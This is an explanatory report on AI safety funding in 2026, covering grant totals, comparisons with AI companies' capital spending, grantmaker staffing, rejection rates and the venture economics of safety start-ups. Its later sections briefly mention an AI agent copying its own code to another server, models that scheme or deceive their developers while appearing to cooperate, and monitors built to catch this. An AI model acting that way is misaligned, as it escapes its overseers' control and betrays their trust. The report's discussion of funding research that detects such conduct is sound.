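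The largest doubt is whether the money will arrive, especially the $650 million that the list expects from the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis. A cautious total would halve that amount, remove the $50 million overlap and take off $150 million in case Manifund is right about biosecurity:

$1,852 million − $325 million − $50 million − $150 million = $1,327 million.

With that total, the ratio to the four companies' capital spending becomes 1 to 550.

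Timing also matters, because most of these figures are commitments that recipients will spend over several years, while capital spending is closer to what companies pay out during the year. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* avoided this mismatch where it could by counting money when organisations used it for their work. If recipients spend half of each year's commitments immediately and half in the following year, they will spend (566 + 1,852) ÷ 2 = $1,209 million in 2026, and the ratio becomes about 1 to 600. This rough adjustment changes the result more than all the double counting does.

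### Why Coefficient's 2025 giving has three totals

Coefficient supplied most of the safety funding in 2025. Its reported giving that year is $324 million, $351 million or $409 million, depending on the source.

- **$324 million** is the sum of 189 grants in the public list of its Navigating Transformative AI Fund.
- **$409 million** adds another $85 million from 43 grants by its Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund, which isn't limited to AI.
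- **$351 million** is Coefficient's own total for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding.

The third figure covers only certain kinds of AI work, so it should be smaller than the first if the AI fund's list were complete. Some of the difference may be fieldbuilding grants that Coefficient made from the other fund, and some may be grants it hasn't published. The public lists for 2026 have large gaps. In Manifund's November update they added up to $287 million, less than Coefficient said it had committed in August alone.

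The lists also change after the year ends. Over two weeks in September 2026, the 2025 total for the catastrophic risks fund fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because Coefficient changed the dates or categories of some grants.

The $351 million figure is best for measuring growth, since Coefficient gives comparable figures for 2024 and 2026. Manifund's table compares the $409 million from the lists with the $1 billion from Coefficient's own statement, which makes growth look slower. Using $351 million lowers the 2025 total for all funders to $508 million and makes the 2026 increase 3.6-fold instead of 3.3-fold.

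### Governments and start-ups

A broader count adds public money and investment in safety start-ups. Estimates of government spending are poor. Longterm Wiki puts it at $100 million a year, while EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* gives about $160 million for 2024–2025. *Safety Research & Resources* also lists Open Philanthropy at about $10 million a year and rates that number as highly reliable, although the funder committed $168 million in 2024. With newer programmes such as AI Forge included, $200 million is a reasonable guess for government spending in 2026, but the true figure could easily be twice that.

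Start-up money depends on which companies qualify. A firm that sells tools for monitoring AI agents probably should, at least in part. Anthropic's founders also started their company because they were worried about safety, and it raised $65 billion in a single private round in May 2026. Including that round would multiply the safety total about 36 times, even though most of the money will go into building and selling more capable models. If Anthropic is left out and $500 million serves as a placeholder for all other safety start-ups, the second count is

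$1.85 billion + $0.2 billion + $0.5 billion = $2.55 billion.

### Safety teams inside AI companies

The most important missing number is how much companies spend on their safety teams. The survey that put the cost at $32 million a year is badly out of date. Longterm Wiki gives a figure of $300 million a year for AI companies' safety spending and suggests that 5% to 10% of their research staff work on safety, but shows no calculation for either number.

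One indirect way to gauge the gap is to look at what the companies publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, then used a language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety. Over time, the estimated safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic.

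These trends don't measure how much the companies spend. The method gives a short blog post the same weight as a project that took 20 people a year, and the three companies have different standards for what they put on their websites. According to the analysis, Anthropic's safety work may not have shrunk, because the share would also fall if its product teams started publishing more.

Research budgets give a better sense of how much AI companies might spend on safety. Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World, a trade publication. At that rate, it would spend about $19.5 billion over a full year. Nobody outside the company knows what share goes to safety, but 1% would be $195 million, 5% would be $974 million, and 10% would be $1.95 billion, which is more than all 13 of Manifund's funders together expect to give.

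Estimating safety spending from headcount gives a much lower figure. If 5% of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees work on safety and each costs $1 million a year with overheads, the company spends $265 million on safety, about a quarter of the figure from taking 5% of its research budget. The estimates differ so much because a large part of the research budget pays for computing. Epoch AI found that at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, the final training of released models took only a small share of research computing. The rest goes to things like experiments, and a safety team's share of that computing may be larger or smaller than its share of staff.

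The size of the gap is also uncertain because it depends on what counts as safety research. A company could count the training that stops its chatbot from insulting customers as safety research or as product development, and its accountants have no reason to separate the two.

The third count is therefore a range, from $2.85 billion to $5.45 billion. The low figure adds Longterm Wiki's $300 million to the second count. The high figure adds $2.9 billion instead, assuming that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have research budgets as large as Anthropic's and that all three spend 5% on safety. The difference between the two figures is larger than everything in Manifund's table.

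### What counts as commercial investment?

Capital spending is the largest commercial figure and the easiest to check, because listed companies report it every quarter. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists four companies' October forecasts for 2026: $220 billion for Amazon, $195 billion to $205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135 billion to $145 billion for Meta. The four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, up 84% from a year earlier. Manifund's database of AI safety funding, which has dated grants going back to 2007, records $3.5 billion in total, about as much as the four companies spent every day and a half in that quarter.

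The research firm TrendForce expects a wider group of nine cloud companies, including Oracle and four Chinese firms, to spend more than $957 billion in 2026 and $1.531 trillion in 2027 (金融界, *TrendForce上调九大云巨头资本开支预测 今年总额将超9570亿美元*, 2026).

Much of this money has little to do with developing the most advanced models. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and data centres also store files and run ordinary software. The leading AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15%, including the capacity that served its customers. The leading developers' share may have grown since, but capital spending is still a poor measure of how much companies spend on making AI more capable.

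Private investment is closer to what people usually mean by "funding". Venture investors put an estimated $190 billion into AI in 2025, and two deals in 2026 have almost matched that, totaling $187 billion. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March (Your AI Reference, 2026), and Anthropic's round was $65 billion (The Next Web, *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, 2026).

Companies don't spend investors' money as soon as they receive it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to go public and still had $131 billion in cash. A ratio based on money raised would count most of that cash as if it were already funding AI development.

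The commercial figures also overlap far more than the safety grants do. Suppose an investor gives Anthropic a dollar, Anthropic uses it to rent computing from Google, and Google spends it on a data centre. The same dollar then appears in private investment, in Anthropic's research budget and in Google's capital spending. Anthropic has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing, so adding these categories would count enormous sums two or three times.

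For research alone, the most natural comparison is with company research budgets. If the three leading developers each spend as much as Anthropic, their combined budget is about $58 billion a year. Equal spending is an assumption, since Google doesn't publish a separate budget for DeepMind and OpenAI is not yet publicly traded.

The table divides each commercial figure by each count of safety funding. An entry of 100 means companies spend or raise $100 for every dollar of safety funding.

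| Commercial figure for 2026 | Grants alone ($1.85bn) | Plus governments and start-ups ($2.55bn) | Plus company teams, low guess ($2.85bn) | Plus company teams, high guess ($5.45bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers' research budgets ($58bn, assumed) | 31 | 23 | 20 | 11 |
| Two largest private rounds ($187bn) | 101 | 73 | 66 | 34 |
| Four companies' capital spending ($730bn) | 395 | 286 | 256 | 134 |
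| Nine companies' capital spending ($957bn) | 517 | 375 | 336 | 176 |

The highest ratio (bottom left) is nearly 50 times the lowest (top right), although every entry describes the same year. A campaigner who wants to shock people can therefore cite a far larger gap than a company that wants to reassure them. The first column is the most useful for independent researchers, who can't normally draw on a company's internal budget.

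Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November IPO, according to Ruwitch (2026) in *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand*. That is about 44 times what all the funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or $183 million a day, so the company takes in the equivalent of a year's safety giving about every ten days.

### The 1 to 250 ratio

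People often say that the world spends about 250 times as much on AI capabilities as on safety, but the number is hard to trace. One online commenter, who used it in 2026 to argue for more safety companies, credited it only to "some estimates" and gave no year or amounts for either kind of spending. Without those details, nobody can check the original calculation, but readers can still see which figures would produce the same ratio.

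Estimates of safety spending in 2024 are often around $100 million. At a ratio of 250 to 1, that implies only $25 billion of commercial spending, far less than the large technology companies were already investing in data centres. The ratio fits 2025 better. Venture investment that year was an estimated $190 billion, which implies $760 million of safety spending. Manifund's funders gave $566 million, which leaves $194 million for governments and company safety teams. That remainder is plausible but probably too low, given the size of the companies' research budgets.

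The 2026 ratio in the table closest to 1 to 250 is 1 to 256, which compares four companies' capital spending with grants, governments, start-ups and a low guess for company teams. It is similar in size to the 2025 ratio but has almost nothing else in common with it. Anyone who quotes 1 to 250 as a fixed fact about the field could therefore be right by accident, even though the amounts behind it have changed several times over.

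Safety funding has grown faster than the capital spending of TrendForce's nine companies in percentage terms, but the gap in dollars has roughly doubled, from $464 billion in 2025 to $955 billion in 2026. The companies are increasing their capital spending by 106% in 2026, which implies that they spent about $465 billion in 2025. The ratio of safety grants alone to this spending was about 1 to 820 in 2025 and is 1 to 517 in 2026. If TrendForce's forecast for 2027 is right, funders will have to give nearly $3 billion that year to keep the ratio at its 2026 level.

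### Does a large ratio mean too little safety research?

A large ratio is weak evidence of a shortage of safety funding, because companies spend most of their capital on buildings, chips and power equipment, while safety organisations mostly pay people. At the $500,000 per researcher in the earlier hypothetical lab, $1.85 billion would pay for 3,700 people. The four companies' $730 billion would pay for almost 1.5 million, nearly all of whom the field would first have to train.

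The ratio can also change for reasons unrelated to risk. According to the report in 金融界, forecasts for capital spending have risen partly because construction and financing have become more expensive. If the price of chips doubled and companies bought the same number, the ratio would get worse without AI systems becoming more dangerous. Risk can also rise with little change in the ratio, for example if a cheaper training method lets a small company build a dangerous model.

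Other industries don't offer an easy benchmark for safety spending. The same clinical trials test whether a drug works and whether it harms people, so even in a heavily regulated industry, spending on safety can't be cleanly separated from spending on the product.

The economist Jones takes a different approach in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, which starts from the size of the danger and ignores what AI companies spend. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. For someone facing a 1% chance of death, removing the risk is therefore worth

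0.01 × $10 million = $100,000.

That is more than a year of economic output per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, the amount comes to about $5,000 per person a year, or roughly 5% of national output. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its output to deal with a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

The conclusion depends on how much of the risk the money removes. Jones's $100,000 is the value of removing all of it. A research programme that removes only a thousandth of a 1% risk is worth $100 per person. For 340 million Americans, that is $34 billion, or $1.7 billion a year over 20 years, close to what funders worldwide expect to give in 2026. A programme that removes a tenth of the risk is worth $170 billion a year. So the method can justify anything from today's budget to a hundred times as much, even among people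 who agree on the size of the risk. By this method, present spending would be worthwhile even if it achieved very little, provided that the risk is about 1% and the research doesn't make things worse.

*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) turns Jones's result back into a multiple of current spending. It estimates that the world spent just over $100 million on safety in 2024 and argues that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times more, or about $300 billion to $1.5 trillion a year. The 2024 estimate was too low, since Coefficient alone committed more than that. The same target, based on the same estimate of the danger, is about 160 to 810 times the $1.85 billion figure for 2026.

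The comparison with defence also depends on which safety funding figure is used. *If you spend 8000 times less on AI alignment* objects to how little money alignment gets compared with the military. An American defence budget of about $850 billion is 8,000 times $106 million, so the number probably comes from a similar estimate of safety spending. At the 2026 level of giving, the defence budget would be about 460 times safety funding.

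One reader of that post objected that a government knows how to buy more defence, by ordering more of what it already has or developing better weapons, but "It is not clear to me how to buy AI safety." The author agreed that this was an important question, but asked readers to imagine a large military power whose enemies are developing drone swarms that could destroy its tanks and aircraft carriers. That country wouldn't cut its defence budget to a tenth just because it didn't yet know which defence would work. This is a good argument for paying people to look for solutions, but a weaker one for any particular sum, because the search may be limited by ideas or skilled people as well as by money.

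A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* worried that spending $100 billion a year could leave the world worse off than spending nothing. People trying to reduce AI risk already accuse one another of increasing it, so a government that hands out money quickly could fund harmful projects along with useful ones. The danger is presumably much smaller at $2 billion a year, but Coefficient's commitments have already grown about sixfold in two years.

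## Is money what safety research lacks?

Coefficient Giving expects to commit more to AI safety in 2026 than all the other funders on Manifund's list combined, but in September it named staff time as the main limit on its impact. In the spring, when it was trying to hire at least ten people, Coefficient Giving (2026) wrote, "Our biggest bottleneck is people, not funding." Luke Muehlhauser, one of its managing directors, estimated at the time that a newly hired AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and perhaps more than $100 million.

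80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide that quotes this estimate, adds that other major funders report the same shortage. These sources have an interest in making the job sound important. Coefficient wanted applicants, and it is the main funder of 80,000 Hours. The spring hiring notice also gave a lower average, $10 million or more a year per grantmaker. Still, the field has few staff for the amount of money involved. Manifund's estimates of AI safety staff at its 13 funders add up to about 140 full-time posts, so each post would account for

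$1,852 million ÷ 140 ≈ $13 million

in 2026. Many of those people work in operations or communications and don't choose grants at all.

### How money sits unspent while projects wait

A rich donor's money normally stays in investments until somebody recommends a grant. Suppose a donor sets aside $100 million for the year and employs four grantmakers, each of whom can complete 20 grants averaging $1 million. Together they give out $80 million. The other $20 million stays invested, and the proposals they had no time to read get no funding.

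The team could spend the full $100 million by raising the average grant to $1.25 million, and a funder that is short of staff has good reason to do so. If every investigation takes 20 hours, a grantmaker gives away $1,500 per hour of work with grants of $30,000 and $150,000 with grants of $3 million. Giving away $1 billion in grants of $30,000 would take about 33,000 investigations, or about 370 people working full time for a year. A good $30,000 project can therefore go unfunded even in a field with a billion-dollar donor.

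The unspent money remains available and may even grow, but the project may fall through during the wait. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who left a major AI lab to start an organisation with Coefficient's support. Both had other offers, and Brewer thinks Coefficient would probably have lost the two researchers if it had decided more slowly.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's twelve part-time evaluators recommended $63 million in a single round, which is one reason to doubt Coefficient's staff shortage. Coefficient could presumably give more to groups it already knows. But SFF's evaluators choose among applicants, while Coefficient's staff increasingly decide which organisations ought to exist and then look for founders, which takes much longer. Coefficient also expects to keep refusing good proposals to concentrate on its most important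 bets, so its staff shortage is partly a result of its own standards. Those standards make sense if its best grants do far more good than its decent ones, but the effects of safety research are very hard to measure.

Some grantmakers doubt that more staff time would help much. Peter Favaloro, who funded technical safety research when Coefficient was still called Open Philanthropy, agreed that the organisation had too few staff. But when his team looked for the opportunities it was missing, it was somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, a departing manager of the Long-Term Future Fund argues that the field mainly needs to get better at noticing important ideas that others overlook. Full-time grantmakers may be badly placed to do that, because they spend little time doing research or running organisations.

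Coefficient also describes a shortage of founders and researchers. Hiring another grantmaker eases that shortage only if the new hire brings in people who would otherwise have done something else.

### What rejection rates can and can't measure

The best-known evidence of unmet demand comes from small funding rounds. grantmaking.ai funded 33 of 581 applications in summer 2026. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which Max Harms manages alone, funded eight of more than 100 applications in its first round. A corrigible AI system lets people correct it or shut it down, and points out its own flaws. According to *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1*, applicants asked for about $2.5 million and received $132,000.

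Funders with plenty of money can have similar rates, so these rates alone don't show a severe shortage. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) describes a call for organisations that help people find high-impact work, in AI safety and other fields. Coefficient funded 28 of 474 applicants, or about 6%, but it received so many good applications that it awarded $13 million instead of the planned $5 million or so.

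| Funding round | Applications | Funded | Share funded | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grantmaking.ai | 581 | 33 | 5.7% | $1 million |
| Corrigibility Research Fund | Over 100 | 8 | Under 8% | $132,000 |
| Coefficient Giving's careers call | 474 | 28 | 5.9% | $13.1 million |
| UK AISI's Alignment Project | Over 800 | 60 | Under 7.5% | From a £27 million pool |

A rejection rate depends on how many people apply, and applying has become very cheap. Harms received many applications that AI had obviously written, and some from outright scammers. In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, Harms rates about 75% of applications as not promising, 15% as promising and 10% as very promising. If there were 100 applicants, 25 of them deserved a serious look and 17 of those got nothing. The average request was about $30,000, so the worthwhile projects left over needed roughly

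17 × $30,000 = $510,000,

about a fifth of what all the applicants had asked for.

The same method works for grantmaking.ai. Its reviewers endorsed 91 applications, 58 of which received no money. Funding those 58 at the round's average grant of about $30,000 would have cost $1.76 million, compared with over $16 million for every rejected applicant. Adding the $1.76 million to the earlier estimate gives about $2.3 million, or 0.2% of what Coefficient plans to commit in 2026. That total may count some people twice, because Lightcone Commons imports applications from grantmaking.ai and the corrigibility fund encouraged rejected applicants to apply there.

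Rejection figures can also understate the gap because they leave out people who take a safe job instead of applying. FAR.AI's page *Grantmaking* describes a programme, paid for by a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy, that considered only researchers nominated by experts because FAR.AI lacked the capacity to evaluate others. Some funders also reject projects they like because they can't evaluate them properly. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) covers a programme for many causes that funded 42 of 654 applicants. Its organiser turned down some great ideas because he couldn't assess them deeply enough, and others because of conflicts of interest or a lack of money.

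Evaluators also make mistakes. Harms had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, assess 93 of the applications separately, and their assessments of whether an applicant was promising differed in 21% of cases. After a second look, Harms adopted Claude's assessment in about 13% of all cases. Most of those changes were downgrades, but about 4% of applicants went from "not promising" to "promising", and a funder with less time would have missed them.

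A more direct measure of a funding gap is the number of grants that evaluators have approved but can't pay for. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants mostly for AI safety, had this problem in 2023. Its applications had risen from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90, while donations had fallen. Bergal (2023) estimated that the fund's new, higher standard would have excluded 28% of the grants it made earlier in 2022. According to EA Funds' *April 2023* (2023), the fund also put on hold, for lack of money, roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that still met its standard.

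### First grants to individuals

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, although total AI safety funding was growing fast. Since 2017 it had made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000. Many organisations received their first money from it. It made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024, but its public database lists only 20 for 2025.

The fund's managers wanted to do other work. The fund belonged to a charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and some of the grants the managers liked best created extra work and legal risk for it. These were grants to individuals, companies and projects close to political advocacy, and the departing manager had begun to avoid them to suit the charity's procedures. About $2.8 million of the remaining money was set aside for existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons. Another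 $0.9 million went to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

EA Funds, which runs the new fund, says its grants will typically be below $150,000. It argues that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens, and that many large funders don't make grants that small. It also thinks the fund could usefully spend several times its starting money. By 1 November it had published no grants and was warning applicants to expect longer waits than usual.

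BlueDot Impact has become the main source of first grants. It began with something much smaller: BlueDot Impact's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* describes 77 awards, mostly a few hundred dollars each for computing and access to AI models. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* lists four programmes with these totals in November 2026:

| Programme | Purpose | Awarded | Grants | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
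| Rapid | A project, event or test of an idea | $4.3m | 1,359 | $3,200 |
| Career transition | A full-time move into the field | $5.3m | 84 | $63,000 |
| Seed | The first 6–12 months of a new project | $1.5m | 19 | $79,000 |
| Media | Journalists and other creators | $0.8m | 11 | $73,000 |

The $11.9 million total includes biosecurity but is still about twice what the LTFF gave in a good year. Beginners as a group are therefore probably better funded than in 2023, but some remain at a disadvantage. BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants* says that people already in its community are more likely to get money, and BlueDot can't send payments to India or China.

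Beginners also have fewer places to apply for funding. In September 2026 Coefficient handed its career grants over to BlueDot, which depends partly on Coefficient's money, so an applicant whom BlueDot misjudges can no longer apply to Coefficient's programme instead.

### Groups between small and large funders

Funders nominally cover every size of grant. BlueDot gives grants of up to $200,000, and Project Tailwind, Coefficient's call for new founders, starts at that amount. Halcyon Futures, which helps start new organisations, offers non-profits up to $3 million. Funding is harder to find for a group that has staff but is neither new nor well known, and whose current grant is about to end.

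Apart Research, which helps technical people from more than 26 countries publish safety research, was due to run out of funding in June 2025 and appealed for help on Manifund. It raised $135,000, of which $115,000 came from four regrantors, including $100,000 from Richard Ngo. Apart had a record that donors could check, but most of this money still depended on one person's decision.

For a group like this, a late grant can do as much damage as a rejection. Suppose it spends $100,000 a month, has four months of reserves and applies to a funder that takes six months to decide. It runs out of money two months before the funder decides. Unless somebody lends it $200,000, it has to cut staff even if the funder approves the grant.

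### Computing and pay

Large computing budgets are one of the clearest cases where more money would help immediately. A lab can double its computing within days, but it may need a year to hire five good researchers. A grantmaker can also increase the computing budget of a team it trusts without a new investigation.

Smaller groups have a harder time getting enough money. Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and other funders offered up to $10 million in total for research on how several AI systems behave together, with a maximum of $1 million per project over one to two years. Each grant has to cover salaries as well as computing, and an experiment that trains a large model can easily use it up. Some research also needs more than money, since a researcher who wants to study the internal workings of an unreleased model needs the developer's permission.

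Pay is a problem even for well-funded groups, because they compete with AI companies that offer shares as well as salaries. At the hypothetical ten-person lab with average pay of $250,000 and a budget of $5 million, doubling salaries would add at least $2.5 million a year, half the current budget, and staff would still have no shares. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for Tailwind's founders, says that new organisations can pay competitive salaries and that concerns about pay are "usually a solvable problem". If one non-profit outbids another for staff, donors pay more for the same research. Higher salaries increase the amount of research only if they attract people who would otherwise do less useful work.

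### Work that donors avoid

Policy advocacy can go unfunded even when money is plentiful. American charities may not support election candidates and can do only limited lobbying, so many funders avoid both. BlueDot's rapid grants exclude party-political campaigning, and the Corrigibility Research Fund can't pay for lobbying. Lightcone Commons can support a wider range of recipients, including companies and American non-profits that are allowed to lobby much more than charities. But donors may still fear the publicity, and some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours they regretted funding advocacy because it had caused a political backlash.

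Some kinds of technical research may be neglected too. In *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026), Harms, who has an obvious interest in promoting corrigibility research, argues that nearly all safety funding goes to evaluation, control or interpretability. Yet the fund received almost no proposals on three of the topics Harms most wanted to see: philosophical work on corrigibility, a mathematical definition of it, and its effects on the welfare of AI systems. Those topics first need people with a plan. The fund's eight small grants may still help produce such people, since several went to newcomers who might otherwise have worked on something else.

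### Attempts to raise absorptive capacity

Absorptive capacity is how much more money a field can spend well in a given period. It grows slowly because organisations need time to find leaders, hire staff and learn which projects work. Coefficient is spending faster partly so that more organisations will be ready to use gifts from AI company staff if they arrive.

Project Tailwind, which opened in September 2026, offers money in three stages. The last column shows how many researchers the largest grant could support at the hypothetical lab's cost of $500,000 per researcher per year.

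| Stage | Amount | Period | Researchers at the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed: test an idea and build a team | $200,000–$2m | 9–18 months | About 3 |
| Seed: launch and expand an organisation | $2m–$20m | 18–36 months | About 13 |
| Scale: grow a proven team or back exceptional founders | $20m–$200m or more | Assumed 3 years | About 130 |

A team that makes good progress can apply for seed money three months after its first grant, without waiting for the first stage to end. Coefficient Giving also pays a bounty for successful referrals, runs a programme of talent scouts and holds pitch days with other organisations. It particularly wants people from leading AI companies, many of whom it thinks could do more good by starting their own projects. They know how the most advanced systems work, and hiring them doesn't take anyone away from another non-profit. But they also tend to share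 their former employers' assumptions, and some may still own stock in those companies.

BlueDot runs a shorter programme, a five-day Incubator Week in San Francisco where founders can win up to $200,000. The 50 participants so far have raised more than $10 million from outside funders. EA Funds makes a good argument that such programmes can increase the supply of founders, because more people will try if they have less to lose. A guaranteed year of salary can matter a lot to someone with a family and a secure job.

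Coefficient has also shortened its investigations, which can help as much as hiring. If an investigation takes 20 hours instead of 40, the same team can look at twice as many proposals. By October, Coefficient was advertising no jobs, although it still invited people to register their interest.

### The risks of growing quickly

Faster decisions let more bad grants through, and the share of bad grants rises when funders choose from proposals that others have rejected. Suppose 20 of 100 proposals are good, and a funder approves 75% of the good ones and 10% of the bad. It funds 15 good projects and 8 bad ones, so about two-thirds of its grants go to good projects. Only 5 good proposals remain among the 77 it turned down. If a second funder with equal skill chooses from those 77, it approves about 4 good projects and 7 bad ones, so only about a third of its grants go to good projects.

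80,000 Hours warns new grantmakers about this adverse selection. The proposals still looking for money are worse on average because they include the weak ones that other funders rejected. A second funder can do better if it knows something the first didn't, or if the first ran out of time or rejected proposals for reasons unrelated to quality. Adding money and evaluators without new knowledge produces worse results with each round.

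A bad grant can also do harm beyond wasting its budget. Some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they had funded poor research that discredited a promising approach. Others may then avoid the approach for years. Harms accepts a little fraud as a consequence of backing unknown people, which is reasonable for a grant of $20,000 but much less so for one of $20 million.

Rapid hiring also strains organisations. If a lab of ten doubles its staff each year, it has 40 people after two years, at least 30 of whom have been there for less than two years. The original ten, who may have been the lab's best researchers, now spend much of their time interviewing and managing. Renewing a team's funding early adds to the risk, because three months of work can show that the team is energetic but rarely that its research is right.

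Organisations with the largest grants also have fewer alternatives when those grants end. Redwood Research's latest award is worth more than $35 million a year. If Coefficient did not renew it, all the money SFF recommended for 114 organisations in its 2026 main round would cover the loss for less than two years. A small group can often replace a lost grant by asking a few regrantors, as Apart did, but an organisation that has grown to Redwood's size on one donor's money would probably have to dismiss most of its staff if that donor stopped funding it.

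## What must a safety company offer a venture investor?

Because of the way venture funds make money, a safety company that wants to sell them shares has to offer a chance to own part of a very large business. Much safety research can't offer that, however good it is.

### The arithmetic of a fund

A fund's managers have about ten years to return money to its outside investors, known as limited partners. They usually choose companies in the first few years, reserve some money for later rounds, and then help those companies towards an exit. A start-up that receives its first investment in year four may have only six years to reach an exit, although limited partners often agree to an extension.

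Suppose a $100 million fund aims to triple its money and owns 10% of each of its companies when they exit. It needs exits worth

$300 million ÷ 0.10 = $3 billion.

A final stake of 10% is realistic. An investor who buys 20% of a company and then buys nothing in three further sales of 20% each ends up with 10.2%.

The managers' pay raises the target. They commonly take a yearly fee of about 2% of the fund, plus 20% of the profit. The fund has to take in $350 million for the limited partners to receive $300 million, which is their original $100 million plus 80% of the $250 million profit. That requires $3.5 billion of exits. The yearly fees can take up to $20 million over ten years, leaving $80 million to invest.

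The table shows how a fund that put $4 million into each of 20 companies might reach $300 million, ignoring the managers' share of the profit.

| Outcome | Companies | Price of each company | Fund's 10% share, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 12 | $0 | $0 |
| Small sale | 5 | $40m | $20m |
| Good sale | 2 | $400m | $80m |
| Very large exit | 1 | $2bn | $200m |

Without the $2 billion company, the limited partners would wait ten years just to get their money back. The managers can't tell in advance which company will grow that large, so they ask whether each one plausibly could. A safety consultancy that was certain to be worth $40 million would make its founders rich, but would return only the $4 million the fund had put in.

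If buyers pay ten times annual revenue for a growing software company, a $2 billion exit requires $200 million of revenue a year. The company could get that from 2,000 businesses paying $100,000 each. If it sold only to developers of the most advanced models, it might have ten customers and would need $20 million a year from each. Buyers sometimes pay 20 times revenue or more. At 20 times, the company would need $10 million a year from each developer, but few safety teams could sell that much testing to all of them.

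An AI developer might also buy a start-up for its staff and technology, even if it has little revenue. A company with only a few possible customers may have no other way to earn its investors a large return. Its founders then have a reason to keep their best results secret, since the buyer would be paying for knowledge that its rivals lack.

Smaller funds can accept smaller successes. On the same assumptions, a $20 million fund needs $600 million of exits. But its companies will probably need to raise more money later from larger funds, which will look for billion-dollar businesses.

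Lerner and Nanda (2020), in *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation*, worry that only a "very narrow band" of innovations meets these requirements. Software often meets them, because a small team can build a first version cheaply and find out within a year or two whether anyone wants it. A mathematical theory of safe AI might take 15 years to develop and then have no customers.

### Which research has buyers?

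Businesses that use AI will pay to avoid costly failures. They buy evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. AI developers also buy outside tests, partly because customers and regulators trust these tests more than a developer's own assurances. Seldon Labs, which runs a programme for safety start-ups, says companies from its first batch won contracts with xAI and Anthropic.

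New Market Pitch's *All the fundraising deals in the AI safety market* gives examples of what else sells. Lumia Security shows financial firms what AI agents are doing on their networks, and Keycard limits each agent to the systems it needs for its task. Truth Systems turns a law firm's policies into guardrails, or filters that block forbidden outputs. Modulos automates compliance with rules such as the European Union's AI Act, so its market exists largely because of legislation. Governments are also buyers. In-Q-Tel, which invests for US intelligence agencies, backed Dreadnode, which makes tools for attacking AI systems.

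Industrial companies have another reason to pay, since a faulty AI system on a ship or in a power station could kill people. DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, put $2.5 million into the second fund of Juniper Ventures, a San Francisco investor that backs only AI assurance companies. DNV presents the investment as part of a wider plan for assuring AI, and the company could benefit from better testing tools even if the fund made only an ordinary return.

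These customers' worries overlap only partly with those of safety researchers. A monitor that catches an agent copying customer records might also catch one copying its own code to another server, but a bank will pay mainly for the first. Few businesses have a reason to pay for tests of scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. Apollo Research, which runs such tests, has received both grant money and venture capital. The Frontier Model Forum lists a grant to it for monitors that look for scheming without access to a model's internal workings, and Juniper's second fund has invested in it.

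Theory, public warnings and most policy work have no obvious buyer. Anyone can read a published theorem for free, and a warning about a dangerous model may hurt the companies best able to pay for it. More Light, a non-profit that protects whistleblowers at AI companies, sought about $700,000 for its first year, according to Catalyze Impact, a London programme for new safety organisations. These whistleblowers may have lost their jobs, and their former employers are unlikely to pay for the service. Policy research can create a market for others, as the AI Act did for Modulos, but the researchers who propose a law don't get a share of the sales.

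It is disputed whether interpretability companies can offer the returns venture investors need. NeuronFeed's *Juniper Ventures*, a page in a database of AI investments, lists a $150 million round for the interpretability company Goodfire in February 2026, at a valuation of $1 billion or more. An investor who bought in at $1 billion would need a $3 billion exit to triple their money, or a larger one if later share sales diluted their stake. If Goodfire were valued at ten times its revenue, a $3 billion exit would require about $300 million in annual sales.

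Customers might pay that much for tools that show why a model keeps making an expensive mistake, or that extract what a scientific model has learned about a disease. It's less obvious that many would pay to learn whether a future model is deceiving its developer, the question that most interests safety researchers. If the same tools can explain a wrong medical prediction and detect when a model is lying, ordinary customers will pay for safety research without meaning to. If not, a company under pressure to grow will probably develop lie detection last.

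### How much have investors put in?

New Market Pitch, which sells market reports, counted $817 million in 33 deals between January 2025 and March 2026, but its totals are inconsistent. It says the investor Lightspeed joined deals worth $102 million, but the five it names add up to $235 million. Its *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* puts the 2025 total at about $626 million, while the 2025 deals among the 33 add up to $544 million. The individual deals are more useful because most come from the companies' own announcements or press reports about them.

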